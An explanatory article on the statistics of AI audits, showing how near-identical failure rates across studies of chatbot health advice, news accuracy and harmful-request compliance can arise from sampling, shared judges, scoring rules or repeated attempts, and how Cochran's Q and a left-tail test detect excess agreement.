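# When Near-Identical Failure Rates Across AI Audits Point to a Measurement Artifact

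## Why close agreement between AI audits can be a warning sign

An AI audit is a study that gives test inputs to one or more AI systems and counts how many outputs fail a stated standard, which may concern harmful instructions, insecure computer code, bad medical advice or misreported news. The main result is usually one percentage, the failure rate. When several audits report nearly the same rate, the agreement is often a good reason to trust it more, but it can also be a measurement artifact, meaning that the way of measuring produced it. A rate based on a limited number of outputs should vary by chance from one audit to the next, and differences in method should make it vary more. If audits agree more closely than this, they may have used the same test questions or scoring procedure, or only the results that fit may have been published.

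### From test item to failure rate

Auditors begin with test items, the questions or tasks they give a system. In February 2025, researchers asked each of five chatbots 50 health questions, ten on each of five subjects, including vaccines and nutrition, and collected 250 responses. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* adds that the team wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation.

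A judge then decides which outputs are failures. The judge can be a person, a keyword rule, a program that scans code, or another AI model. In the health audit, two experts in each subject graded the answers as not, somewhat or highly problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. A scoring rule turns these grades into a failure rate, which is 49.6% if both "somewhat problematic" and "highly problematic" answers count as failures, but 19.6% if only "highly problematic" ones do. Changing the rule therefore moves the rate by 30 percentage points, even with the same answers and the same experts.

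An audit's instrument consists of its test items, its method of collecting outputs, its judge and its scoring rule. The estimand is the exact quantity that the failure rate should estimate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing two failure rates means comparing their estimands, and that the comparison is meaningless if those do not match. For example, the European Broadcasting Union's audit of AI news answers (EBU, 2025) reported that journalists found a significant issue in 45% of more than 3,000 responses. That rate is close to the 49.6% for health, but it concerns sourcing and accuracy in news, while the health figure concerns advice that could hurt a patient. The 45% is also an average across assistants with very different rates. Google's Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its responses, more than double the rate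 of the other assistants, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

### How far apart chance alone should put audits

Suppose five teams each audit a system whose true failure rate is 40%, and each team draws its own 100 outputs at random. Nobody makes a mistake and every judge is perfect. The teams will still get different answers, because each has drawn a different hundred. Statisticians call this sampling error, and its usual size follows from the true rate *p* and the number of outputs *n*:

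standard deviation = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.4 × 0.6/100) ≈ 0.049

That is about 4.9 percentage points. Roughly three in four audits will have failure rates from 35% to 45%, and the gap between the highest and lowest of the five will average about 11 points. So 36%, 39%, 41%, 44% and 47% would be ordinary results.

Now suppose that the five teams report 39%, 40%, 40%, 40% and 41%. A single audit has about a 24% chance of landing within one point of the true rate. The chance that all five do is 0.24 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 1,250. This calculation assumes that the true rate is 40%, but a reviewer doesn't know the true rate and has picked 40% only because the results cluster there. The chance that five results span no more than two points, wherever they fall, is higher, at about 1 in 250. This is still rare, though someone who looks through hundreds of sets of audits should expect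 to find a case or two by luck.

How close is too close depends heavily on sample size. With 1,000 outputs per audit, the standard deviation expected from chance drops to about 1.5 points. With 10,000 it is half a point, so five results within a point of 40% are unsurprising. Each chatbot in the health audit gave only 50 answers, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points. That could easily account for the differences between the problematic shares that ScienceAlert lists (58% for Grok, 52% for ChatGPT, 50% for Meta AI). (The BMJ Group release gives Grok's 58% as the share graded "highly problematic" alone.) The researchers found no significant overall difference between the chatbots, but with 50 answers each, this is weak evidence that they are equally good.

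The formula also assumes that each team draws its outputs independently. Teams that ask the same system the same questions share much of the random variation in their results, so those results should be closer together than the formula predicts.

### Excess agreement and missing variation

A reviewer may meet two different patterns, and they call for different evidence.

Excess agreement is a spread between audits that is smaller than sampling error alone would normally produce, as with the results from 39% to 41%. In 1936 the statistician R. A. Fisher re-examined Gregor Mendel's counts of pea plants and concluded that they fitted Mendel's theory too well (Franklin, 2019). Election polls have raised the same suspicion. According to an analysis carried by NBC Boston during the 2024 US campaign, which calculated how much polls should vary by chance, the actual polls might have been creating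 an illusion of certainty. Some pollsters might even have been guided by other pollsters' results, a practice known as herding.

Missing variation means that audit results differ by no more than sampling error, even though the audits' methods differ enough that a reviewer would expect a wider spread. The ordinary set, from 36% to 47%, would not be odd if all five teams had used the same method on the same system. But if one team used doctors as judges, another used a keyword rule and a third used an AI model, and they tested different chatbots with different questions, the results should have varied more, yet those differences apparently had no effect.

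A statistical test can flag only excess agreement, meaning results that differ less than sampling error predicts. A test based on Cochran's Q (a weighted sum of the squared differences between each result and the pooled result), for example, compares the spread with sampling error, which the reviewer can calculate from the audits themselves. Missing variation passes the test by definition, because the spread is about what sampling error predicts. A similar problem occurs in medical research. *Why sources of heterogeneity in meta-analysis should be investigated* points out that trials which differ clinically should show at least some heterogeneity, meaning variation beyond what sampling error explains. A test's failure to find it is not evidence that the trials agree.

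To judge whether audits agree too closely, a reviewer needs an outside estimate of how much differences in method usually change the results. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) provides one for a single part of the method, the wording of the judge's instructions. Zhang collected responses from six AI models to 400 harmful requests, then had one AI judge score them under 12 differently worded sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. For DeepSeek V3, the share of responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Because the judge scored the same responses each time, chance differences in what the models wrote contributed almost nothing to this range.

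Those 12 rates for DeepSeek V3 have a standard deviation of about 8.8 points. If five audits of 100 outputs differed only in wording of this kind, sampling error and wording together would produce a standard deviation of √(4.9² + 8.8²), or about 10 points. An observed standard deviation of 4.9 would be half the expected value. That alone would not establish an artifact, since five audits would show a spread that small about one time in twelve by chance. The effect of wording also varies between systems. For GPT-4.1, the rates under the same 12 wordings spanned only 2.1 points, so a reviewer who expected the judge's wording to cause large differences would have no good reason to suspect GPT-4.1 audits that agreed closely.

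Test items can matter even more than the judge's wording. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing (2025)* used 36 types of test, each of which alters an input in a known way and checks whether the output responds as it should. Failure rates ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the type. Meta-analyses of AI performance also tend to find wide disagreement between published studies. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models (2025)* combined 20 studies of how accurately such models classify the sentiment of a text, and found variation far beyond sampling error, about 71% of it between studies. Audits that use different methods but show no more spread than sampling error would produce therefore need explaining.

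### Three explanations and what each predicts

Audits may report similar failure rates because the systems do fail at about the same rate. This is plausible because AI models built by different companies resemble each other more than one might think. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even with different makers and designs. On a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)* found that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)*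 found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically seen among human forecasters. Overlapping training data would be a natural explanation for these similarities.

The trouble is that these findings mostly concern *which* questions the models fail, and an audit reports *how many*. Two models can share errors and still have quite different failure rates. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

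*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. The correlation and the rates are separate quantities. If one model errs on 10% of false claims and the other on 5%, and every error of the better model is also an error of the worse one, ρ comes to about 0.69. That is a high correlation, and one rate is still double the other. Shared training makes similar failure rates more believable, particularly for models of similar accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee them.

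A real regularity also does not reduce sampling error. If five audits each tested 100 fresh outputs from the same system, their highest and lowest failure rates would still differ by about 11 points. A real regularity can therefore explain a lack of variation from differences between systems, but not why audits that draw their outputs independently agree more closely than sampling error predicts.

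Another possibility is that the audits used the same items, judge or scoring rule, and so took on the same bias. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish this kind of systematic mismeasurement from sampling variation, and confidence intervals account only for sampling variation. Auditors may share methods openly. DW reports that the broadcasters' news audit used the same methodology as a BBC study of February 2025, which had found significant issues in more than half of the answers it checked. Reusing a methodology is a sensible way to track change over time, but it means the two audits are not independent measurements.

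Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, gives an unusually clear example of agreement that came from the measurement method rather than from a general feature of AI reasoning. Beesetty sorted twelve models' wrong answers to mathematics problems by type of error. The most common type in all twelve was noticing a necessary part of the problem and then dropping or misusing it. But half of the wrong answers showed evidence of more than one type, and the classifier assigned whichever type it tested for first. When Beesetty swapped the order of two tests, a different type became the most common in eleven of the twelve models.

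The remaining explanation is selective reporting. Teams may run several versions of an audit and publish the one whose result is close to a known figure, recheck their work only when the result looks strange, or leave an odd result unpublished. This can happen without cheating, since a team that finds 58% where everyone else has found 40% will reasonably look for a mistake, but probably wouldn't if it had found 41%.

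The three explanations part ways when something changes:

| Explanation | Change the judge | Change the test items | Change the publication route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real regularity | Rates stay close to one another | Rates stay close, if the new items cover the same kind of task | Unpublished audits find similar rates |
| Shared instrument | If the audits shared a judge, rates move together to a new level or come apart | If the audits shared items, rates move together or come apart | Unpublished audits with the same instrument agree too |
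| Selective reporting | Published rates can stay close while teams still choose what to publish | The same | Rates scatter once every completed audit counts |

A new judge can shift every model's harmful share without changing which model ranks worst, so a reviewer could believe the ranking and still distrust the percentages. In one of Zhang's comparisons, rewording the judge's instructions alone raised the harmful share from 13.3% to 33.3% for DeepSeek V3, from 8.3% to 21.1% for GLM-5 and from 4.8% to 18.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The size of these percentages depended largely on the judge's wording. Yet DeepSeek V3 stayed the worst of the three, and it ranked last under all 12 wordings.

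The change also has to be substantial. Replacing an AI judge with a model from another company does not necessarily make the two judges' errors independent. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors only from 0.36 to 0.26 in one of their set-ups. Giving the old judge new instructions may also have little effect. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 AI judges and found them broadly unlikely to change their evaluations when the safety definition departed from the one they already favoured. Two audits with different written standards may therefore have applied much the same standard in practice. If the failure rates stay the same after either kind of change, that is very little evidence of a real regularity.

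A reviewer who sees close results should first make the rates comparable, then test whether they vary less than expected by chance, allowing for any fixed list of test items. The reviewer should next look for shared judges and scoring rules, check for selective publication, and estimate how much independent teams usually differ before deciding whether to pool the audits into one figure.

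## Putting failure rates on a common footing

When the BBC first studied AI answers to news questions, its journalists found some inaccuracy, bias or misrepresentation in 91% of them, according to Digital Content Next's *AI assistants error prone when it comes to news* (2025). Fifteen months later, Forum AI found that chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, as Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports. The two rates are a point apart, but they measure different things. The BBC's figure includes minor flaws in answers about all kinds of news. Forum AI's figure covers only elections, and two of the four chatbots behind it, Claude and Grok, were not in the BBC's study. Forum AI also found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the election answers.

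So before asking whether two rates agree too closely, a reviewer has to find out what each of them counts.

### What to record for each audit

For every audit, the reviewer writes down the same eight things:

- the numerator, as a count of failures and not only a percentage
- the denominator, with a note of what the auditors left out and why
- the unit they counted, such as an answer, a single claim within an answer, or a test item
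- the number of attempts per item, and the rule that turns several attempts into one verdict
- where the test items came from and who chose them
- the judge
- the severity threshold, meaning how bad an output had to be before it counted
- the version and settings of each system, with the dates on which the auditors collected the outputs

The same number of failures can produce very different rates, depending on the denominator. In the news audit that the EBU and the BBC published in October 2025, journalists found significant problems with direct quotations in 128 answers. The full report by DW and the other broadcasters gives this as 12%, because only 1,053 answers contained a direct quotation. As a share of all 2,709 answers, the same 128 failures come to less than 5%. Both percentages are correct, but a reviewer who compared one of them with a rate from a similar audit that used the other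 denominator would not be comparing like with like.

An audit of dangerous instructions would normally count a refusal as a success, but for someone who wanted the news, a refusal is a failure. The broadcasters counted refusals as neither and left them out of the denominator.

Some of these entries will be blank. If the denominator is missing, the reviewer can often recover the planned total by multiplying items by systems by attempts, then use known exclusions to give a range. The BBC's first study put 100 questions to four assistants, for 400 possible answers. Journalists evaluated 362 and found significant issues in 51% of them, or about 185. If none of the 38 missing answers had significant issues, the rate across all 400 would be 46%, and if all of them did, it would be 56%. The same calculation for the October 2025 audit, which evaluated 2,709 of a possible 2,760 answers, gives 44%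 to 46%. Exclusions could therefore matter in the first study but hardly at all in the second.

If an audit doesn't report the number of attempts, the reviewer can also estimate a range for the failure rate, though often a very wide one. If it doesn't report the judge or severity threshold, even a range is usually impossible. The reviewer can look for the missing detail in the appendix and the released code, then ask the auditors. If it can't be found, the reviewer should leave the audit out of any numerical comparison and list it separately with the reason. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed studies that measure how often attempts to elicit harmful output succeed. They found that definitions of the rate were frequently ambiguous and that the released code often omitted the calculation. They warn that such problems are often infeasible to correct afterwards unless somebody logged the data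 in great detail. The existing logs for their own case study were not enough, so they had to run new experiments.

A reviewer should not fill a blank with whatever most other audits did, even though most audits probably take one response per item. Each such guess makes the audits look more alike than anyone knows them to be, and their similarity is what is in question. The reviewer can enter "not reported" or "inferred from the totals", as long as the two are kept distinct.

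### Comparable estimands and valid measurements

Once the sheet is filled in, the reviewer can apply Chouldechova and colleagues' two conditions for comparing rates. The estimands must be comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its estimand.

Chouldechova and colleagues explain the first condition with a medical trial. Suppose researchers report that 65% of patients survived on a new treatment and 40% on the old one, but they followed the first group for two years and the second for three. Neither a larger trial nor a significance test would fix the comparison, because one figure measures two-year survival and the other measures three-year survival. No competent medical journal would publish this, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the equivalent mistake is common in AI audits.

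The second condition can fail because of the test items, even when both audits are meant to measure the same thing. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to break AI companies' usage policies, ten for each of 16 kinds of violation, and reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models for the category of political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against OpenAI's policy and judged that answering would clearly break it in one case, would be borderline in seven, and would be clearly acceptable in two. A high rate on those items is mostly evidence that the models answer political questions, which is not obviously a failure. The second condition also fails when a judge makes more mistakes on one system's outputs than on another's.

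If the rates fail the first condition, their agreement is a coincidence that neither supports the figure nor gives reason to suspect a measurement artifact. If they fail only the second condition, the agreement may still be an artifact, for instance of badly chosen items that both audits used.

### One response or the best of many

The number of attempts per item needs the most care, because it can change a rate enormously without being visible in the headline figure. Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example from Huang and colleagues, who compared two methods of getting an AI model to comply with harmful requests and reported success rates of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for the older one. Huang and colleagues generated one response to each request with the older method. With their own, they generated 392 for each request, had a scoring model pick the most promising, and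 counted a success if the judge accepted it. So 0.31 estimates how often a single response is harmful, while 0.89 roughly estimates how often at least one of 392 responses is.

The effect of those extra attempts is easy to derive. Let *p* be the chance that one response to a given item is a failure. The chance that it is acceptable is 1 − *p*. If the system produces *K* responses independently, the chance that all of them are acceptable is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *K* times. In every other case there is at least one failure, so

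chance of at least one failure in *K* responses = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If a system fails on an item in one out of a hundred responses, an audit that tries the item once has a 1% chance of recording a failure. For the same system, the chance of recording at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%, with 90 attempts, and 98% with 392.

Comparing 0.89 with 0.31 therefore can't show which method works better. The newer method may be better, but the figures would look much the same even if it weren't. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of attempts, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a similar one.

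Two audits can report the same failure rate for very different systems. Suppose one audit takes a single response per item and reports a 40% failure rate. Another takes ten responses per item, counts an item as failed if any of the ten fails, and also reports 40%. If every item has the same chance of failure, the second audit would have found a rate of 1 − 0.6^(1/10), or about 5%, with one response per item. If instead 40% of the items fail every time and the rest never do, it would still have found 40%. The actual single-response rate lies between 5% and 40%, and it can't be narrowed down from the published figure alone.

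Second, a large *K* can produce agreement by itself. Suppose one system fails on 1% of responses to every item and another on 10%. An audit that counts the worst of 392 responses will report 98% for the first and practically 100% for the second. The tenfold difference shrinks to two points because neither rate can exceed 100%. A similar effect may explain a result from Chouldechova and colleagues, who tested one of Meta's older Llama 2 models with 160 published requests. Counting the best of 50 responses to each plain request, they got a rate of 0.83. Chu and colleagues had reported 0.88 for the most successful of 17 specialised methods on that model, also from about 50 attempts. The two teams used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but much of the 0.88 may come from the number of attempts.

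A reviewer also can't convert one kind of rate into the other by plugging the average into the formula. In another experiment, with 100 requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the single-response rate stayed near 20% under most of the model settings they tried, while the rate for the best of 49 responses rose substantially. If 20 requests always succeed and 80 never do, the average is 20%, and it is still 20% after 49 attempts. If every request succeeds a fifth of the time, the average is also 20%, but 49 attempts give almost 100%. The reviewer therefore needs the results for each request to convert the rates. The settings matter too, because repeated attempts don't raise the rate when a system is configured to give the same response every time.

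Some audits count an item as failed if any response fails, while others require more failures. With three attempts per item and a 20% chance of failure on each, an audit that requires one failure will report a rate of 49%, one that requires a majority will report 10%, and one that requires all three will report 1%. The sheet therefore has to include the scoring rule as well as the failure rate.

Dates belong there too, because a failure rate can depend on the length of time it covers. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, but in a handful of cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent. If a chatbot had a 1% chance of getting a question wrong on any given day, independently of other days, it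 would have about an even chance of at least one wrong answer in 70 days. An audit could report either the daily chance or the ten-week chance as the chatbot's failure rate.

### Two news audits, 51% and 45%

The BBC's study of February 2025 and the EBU–BBC study of October 2025 are a good test of the procedure because they look like a successful replication. They used the same method and tested the same four assistants. Journalists found a significant issue in 51% of answers in the first study and 45% in the second, and many readers will have remembered both results as "about half".

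| Entry | BBC, February 2025 | EBU–BBC, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator | About 185 answers | About 1,220 answers |
| Denominator | 362 answers | 2,709 answers |
| Unit | One answer | One answer |
| Attempts | One per question and assistant (inferred from the totals) | One per question and assistant, in each of 23 sets |
| Test items | 100 news questions | 30 news questions, in 14 languages |
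| Judge | BBC journalists | 271 journalists from 22 broadcasters |
| Threshold | A significant issue on any of seven criteria | A significant issue on any of five criteria |
| Systems | Mostly paid versions, December 2024 | Free versions, May and June 2025 |

The two studies differ in most rows. Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses* reports that in the first study, the BBC gave the assistants access to its website and asked them to use BBC articles where possible. The second study asked for sources from 22 broadcasters, so it estimates a failure rate across many languages and bodies of journalism.

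The denominator in the table is smaller than the total in the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), where the 45% appears alongside more than 3,000 evaluated responses. That total includes 353 answers to optional questions that some broadcasters added about local or national stories. The 45% comes only from the 30 questions that every broadcaster asked.

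The severity row also uses an "at least one" rule, counting an answer if it has a significant problem on any criterion. In the second study, 31% of answers had a significant problem with sourcing, 20% with accuracy, 14% with context, and around 6% each with editorialising and with opinion presented as fact. If these problems were independent, about 58% of answers would have at least one. The actual figure was 45%, so the problems tended to occur together in the same answers. Still, adding criteria can raise such a rate but never lower it. The first study's seven criteria and the second's five overlap heavily, but the two thresholds may not be equally strict.

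The overall rate also depends on which assistants are tested. Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of answers, compared with 37% for Microsoft's Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 34%.

The BBC took part in both rounds, so its results allow a closer comparison. DW and its partners compared 362 BBC answers from the first round with 237 from the second and found that the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. That is a drop of 14 points, compared with six in the headline rates. The other broadcasters' results were worse than the BBC's on the whole, so adding them to the second study hid more than half of the change.

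Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 14-point fall. The standard error of the difference is about 4 points if all the answers are treated as independent, though the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger because each question went to four assistants. It's harder to say that the assistants improved by 14 points, because only the broadcaster stayed the same between rounds. The BBC used ChatGPT Enterprise and the Pro versions of Copilot and Perplexity in the first round, and free versions of all the assistants in the second. If paid versions are better, this would make the improvement look smaller than it was. The change in questions would make it look larger. Coordinating 22 broadcasters meant choosing the questions further ahead, so fewer were about stories that were still developing, which assistants are known to handle poorly. The broadcasters claim only a general trend, which seems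 about right.

The improvement was uneven across assistants. The share of the BBC's answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but much of that drop came from Gemini, which fell from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity showed no improvement. Comparing only the similar headline figures would therefore miss the substantial change in the BBC's overall rate, and looking only at that change would miss the lack of improvement in two assistants' accuracy.

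### Problems everywhere, but not at the same rate

In the EBU's full report, the share of assistants' answers with a significant issue ranges from 26% in the lowest set of results to 67% in the highest. There are 23 sets, one for each broadcaster except Finland's Yle, which has two because it evaluated answers in both Finnish and Swedish. The headline of the EBU's press release says that assistants misrepresent news 45% of the time "regardless of language or territory", which could easily be misread as a rate of about 45% in every country.

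Could chance produce a range like that? Each set contains about 118 answers. If the true rate were 45% in all of them, the standard error of one set's rate would be

√(0.45 × 0.55/118) ≈ 0.046

or 4.6 percentage points. The lowest and highest of 23 such rates would typically be about 18 points apart, and the actual gap is 41.

The reviewer can put this more formally with Cochran's Q, which sums the squared distances from the average, measured in standard errors. The lowest set is 19 points (4.15 standard errors) below the average and adds 17.2 to the sum. The highest is 22 points (4.80 standard errors) above the average and adds 23.1, bringing the total for the two sets to about 40.

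If all 23 sets had the same true rate, the full sum should be around 22, one less than the number of sets, and would exceed 40.3 only 1% of the time. The two extreme sets alone add up to almost exactly 40.3, so the full sum must pass that threshold unless the other 21 sets are all right on the average.

The calculation is rough, but one of its simplifications makes it conservative. It treats the answers in a set as random draws from a single pool, but every set contains nearly equal numbers from each of the four assistants, which reduces the chance variation. With the four assistants' separate rates in the formula, the two extremes contribute about 47 instead of 40. However, several assistants may fail on the same question in the same language, perhaps because they all find the same outdated article, and this would make chance differences between sets larger than the formula allows. I doubt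 this could account for a gap of 41 points.

The spread is more striking because the 23 sets had so much in common. All the broadcasters used the same 30 questions, which 18 of them translated into their own languages. The central team gave the 271 journalists written and video briefings, definitions of each rating, and examples of the difference between "some issues" and "significant issues". The journalists didn't know which assistant had written each answer. Each broadcaster's project team then checked every significant issue its journalists had flagged, and the central team made a further check. The rates still ranged from 26% to 67%, despite far more coordination than most separate audits have.

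On accuracy alone, the four assistants were nearly identical, with significant problems in 18% to 22% of their answers. Four equally accurate systems with some 680 answers each would differ by about that much by chance. Across the 23 sets, however, the rate ran from 8% to 40%. It varied much more with the broadcaster that asked the question and graded the reply than with the assistant that answered. The overall rate of about 20% is an average over very different conditions, which were the same for each assistant, but somebody who saw only the comparison of assistants might take it for a constant of current AI systems.

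DW and its partners warn that they did not design the study to compare countries or languages, and that the results for individual broadcasters are less robust than the overall figures. They suggest several reasons the sets may differ. Assistants may be weaker in some languages, a broadcaster may have less material online, or its website may be harder for an assistant to read. The journalists may also have applied the ratings differently despite the briefings, and DW and its partners think this probably explains some of the variation. Because each broadcaster's journalists graded only that broadcaster's answers, a reviewer can't tell from the published rates whether a high failure rate reflects strict grading or bad answers. The reviewer can conclude that the rates differ, but shouldn't use them to rank countries.

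The broadcasters' main point still holds. They wanted to know whether the faults the BBC had found were confined to one organisation or one language, and even in the set with the lowest rate, about a quarter of the answers had significant issues. That is good evidence that problems occur everywhere, but the same data contradict the separate claim that they occur at the same rate everywhere. Press coverage tends to blur the two claims, because "regardless of language" fits either. A reviewer who collects headline figures could record 23 very different results as one consistent 45%.

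In October 2025, the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But the 45% figure from 2025 was still in circulation in July 2026, when the EBU called for AI companies to be held accountable for the accuracy of AI-generated news, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows. Repeating the figure adds no evidence, so a reviewer should enter the study only once, however many articles quote it.

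*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026 with 2,100 factual questions drawn from the same day's BBC reporting in six regional services. The best systems answered over 90% of multiple-choice questions correctly, even about events from a few hours earlier, but their accuracy fell by 11% to 13% when they had to answer in their own words. The gap between their multiple-choice failure rate of under 10% and the EBU's 45% is not evidence of a large improvement over nine months, because a multiple-choice answer can't misattribute a quotation or leave out context, and most of the EBU's significant issues were not errors of fact. The nearest comparison would be between the free-response results and the EBU's 20% for accuracy, but the questions, the chatbots and the definition of an error still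 differ.

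## Testing whether the spread is smaller than chance allows

The 23 sets of results in the broadcasters' news audit differed by far more than chance would produce, and two of them were enough to push Cochran's Q past its usual threshold. If several audits have comparable estimands, an unusually small Q means that their failure rates agree more closely than independent samples should. But a standard meta-analysis tests only for large values of Q, and the two figures usually reported with it don't show when Q is unusually small.

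### Q, I² and the between-study variance

Suppose there are *k* audits, and audit *i* reports a failure rate *y*ᵢ with standard error *s*ᵢ. The reviewer first averages the rates, giving each audit a weight of 1/*s*ᵢ² so that the more precise ones count for more. If the average is *ȳ*, then

*Q* = Σ (*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²/*s*ᵢ²

If the audits all have the same true rate and differ only by independent sampling error, Q should be about *k* − 1. We subtract 1 because the average is calculated from the same audits, so it lies a little closer to their observed rates than the true rate does.

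For large audits, Q then follows a chi-square distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom, as von Hippel (2015) explains in *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses*. With five audits, Q averages 4 and lies between 0.7 and 9.5 about 90% of the time. The usual test for heterogeneity checks whether Q is too far above its average.

Meta-analysts also use Q to calculate two other figures. The between-study variance, τ², estimates how much the true rates differ. For equally precise audits, it is simply the variance of the reported rates minus the sampling variance. I² estimates the share of the total variation that comes from real differences and not from chance:

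*I*² = (*Q* − (*k* − 1))/*Q*

Higgins and López-López (2025) warn in *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis* that people often misread I² as an absolute amount of heterogeneity. Suppose true failure rates average 40% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. I² would be about 27% for audits of 100 outputs each and about 97% for audits of 10,000. The true rates vary just as much in both cases, but the larger audits have much less sampling error.

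### How a result of 0% hides excess agreement

Take five audits of 100 outputs each, with failure rates of 40%, 41%, 40%, 39% and 40%. The average is 40%, so the sampling variance of each audit is 0.4 × 0.6/100 = 0.0024. Three audits are exactly on the average and two are a point away, which gives

*Q* = (0.01² + 0.01²)/0.0024 ≈ 0.083

Cochran's Q was 0.083, compared with an expected value of 4 if the rates differed only by chance, so I² is about −4,700%. The estimated between-study variance is also negative, because the reported rates have a variance of 0.00005 and subtracting the sampling variance of 0.0024 leaves −0.00235.

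I² is a share of variation and τ² is a variance, so neither can be negative, and the standard formulas replace any negative result with zero. The published report then gives I² as 0% and τ² as 0. It would give the same values if Q were 4, or for the ordinary set of results from 36% to 47%, where Q is about 3.0. A reader can't tell from the zeros whether the audits agreed about as closely as chance predicts or nearly fifty times more closely.

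An I² of zero isn't suspicious in itself. Von Hippel shows that when there are no real differences between studies, Q falls below *k* − 1, making I² zero, more than half the time, and 59% of the time for five audits. About a quarter of published meta-analyses report an I² of zero, and presumably most of them have nothing wrong with them.

The cut-off also affects the pooled result. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) explains that random-effects models allow for heterogeneity by assuming that the true effects follow a normal distribution. If the estimated variance of that distribution is zero, the usual version of the model treats the audits as independent samples of one rate, an assumption that a very small Q calls into question.

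### The left-tail test

To test for excess agreement, the reviewer keeps Q and looks at the other end of the chi-square distribution. The left-tail p-value is the probability that Q would be as small as the observed value, or smaller, if the audits had the same true rate and independent errors. With 4 degrees of freedom there is a short formula:

*p* = 1 − e^(−*Q*/2)(1 + *Q*/2)

For a Q of 0.083, this gives a probability of about 0.0008, or 1 in 1,200. That is smaller than the chance of about 1 in 250 that five such audits would span no more than two points, because Q depends on all five results, and three of them are identical.

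A reviewer can often run this test on a published meta-analysis without the original data, because it needs only Q and the number of studies. If the report gives only the p-value of the usual heterogeneity test, the reviewer can subtract it from 1 to get the left-tail value. Here the usual test would give 0.9992, which many reports would round to 1.00.

### Simulating Q instead

The chi-square distribution is only an approximation for audits. Kulinskaya, Dollinger and Bjørkestøl (2009), in *Testing for Homogeneity in Meta-Analysis*, note that it is exact for normally distributed results with known variances. Failure counts are whole numbers, so they are not exactly normal, and auditors usually estimate the variance from the failure rate. If one audit finds 2 failures in 100 outputs and another finds 4, the first gets nearly twice the weight just because it happened to find fewer. An audit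 with no failures has an estimated variance of zero, so the formula for Q divides by zero.

The chi-square approximation can be poor in small studies even when the data are normal. Kulinskaya, Hoaglin and colleagues simulated studies of 20 people each, with no real differences between the studies (*A Q statistic with constant weights for assessing heterogeneity in meta-analysis*, 2021). The usual test for heterogeneity should have had a false-positive rate of 5%, but the rate was about 8% with five studies and 10% with ten. These simulations covered the right tail and differences between averages, so they don't give a correction for audits, but they show why a reviewer shouldn't put much trust in an extreme p-value from the chi-square formula.

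A simulation avoids most of this:

1. Put the outputs from all the audits into one pool. In the example, that is 500 outputs, of which 200 are failures.
2. Shuffle the pool and deal it into five groups of 100, the sizes of the original audits.
3. Calculate Q for the new groups, using the pooled failure rate to work out every group's variance.
4. Repeat the shuffle and the calculation 100,000 times.
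5. Find the share of shuffles in which Q was no larger than the observed value. This share is the left-tail p-value.

For the five audits, the probability is about 0.002, more than double the value from the chi-square formula. With 200 failures to deal out, the only split more even than the observed one is exactly 40 failures in every group. The chi-square curve is smooth, so it doesn't account for the gaps between possible results. If the reviewer instead draws new counts at a 40% failure rate and lets the total vary, the probability is nearer 0.001. Excess agreement is the likely conclusion in each case, but the exact p-value isn't worth arguing over.

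The difference can matter a lot when failures are rare. Suppose five audits of 50 outputs each find exactly one failure. Q is zero, so the chi-square formula gives a left-tail p-value of zero, as if the result were impossible. But if five failures fall at random among 250 outputs, each audit will get exactly one about 4% of the time. The same problem arises when nearly every output fails, because successes are rare.

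The shuffle is valid only if any output could equally well have appeared in any audit. This is false if the audits used a fixed list of test items, and the reviewer then has to calculate the chance variation differently.

### How often medical studies agree too closely

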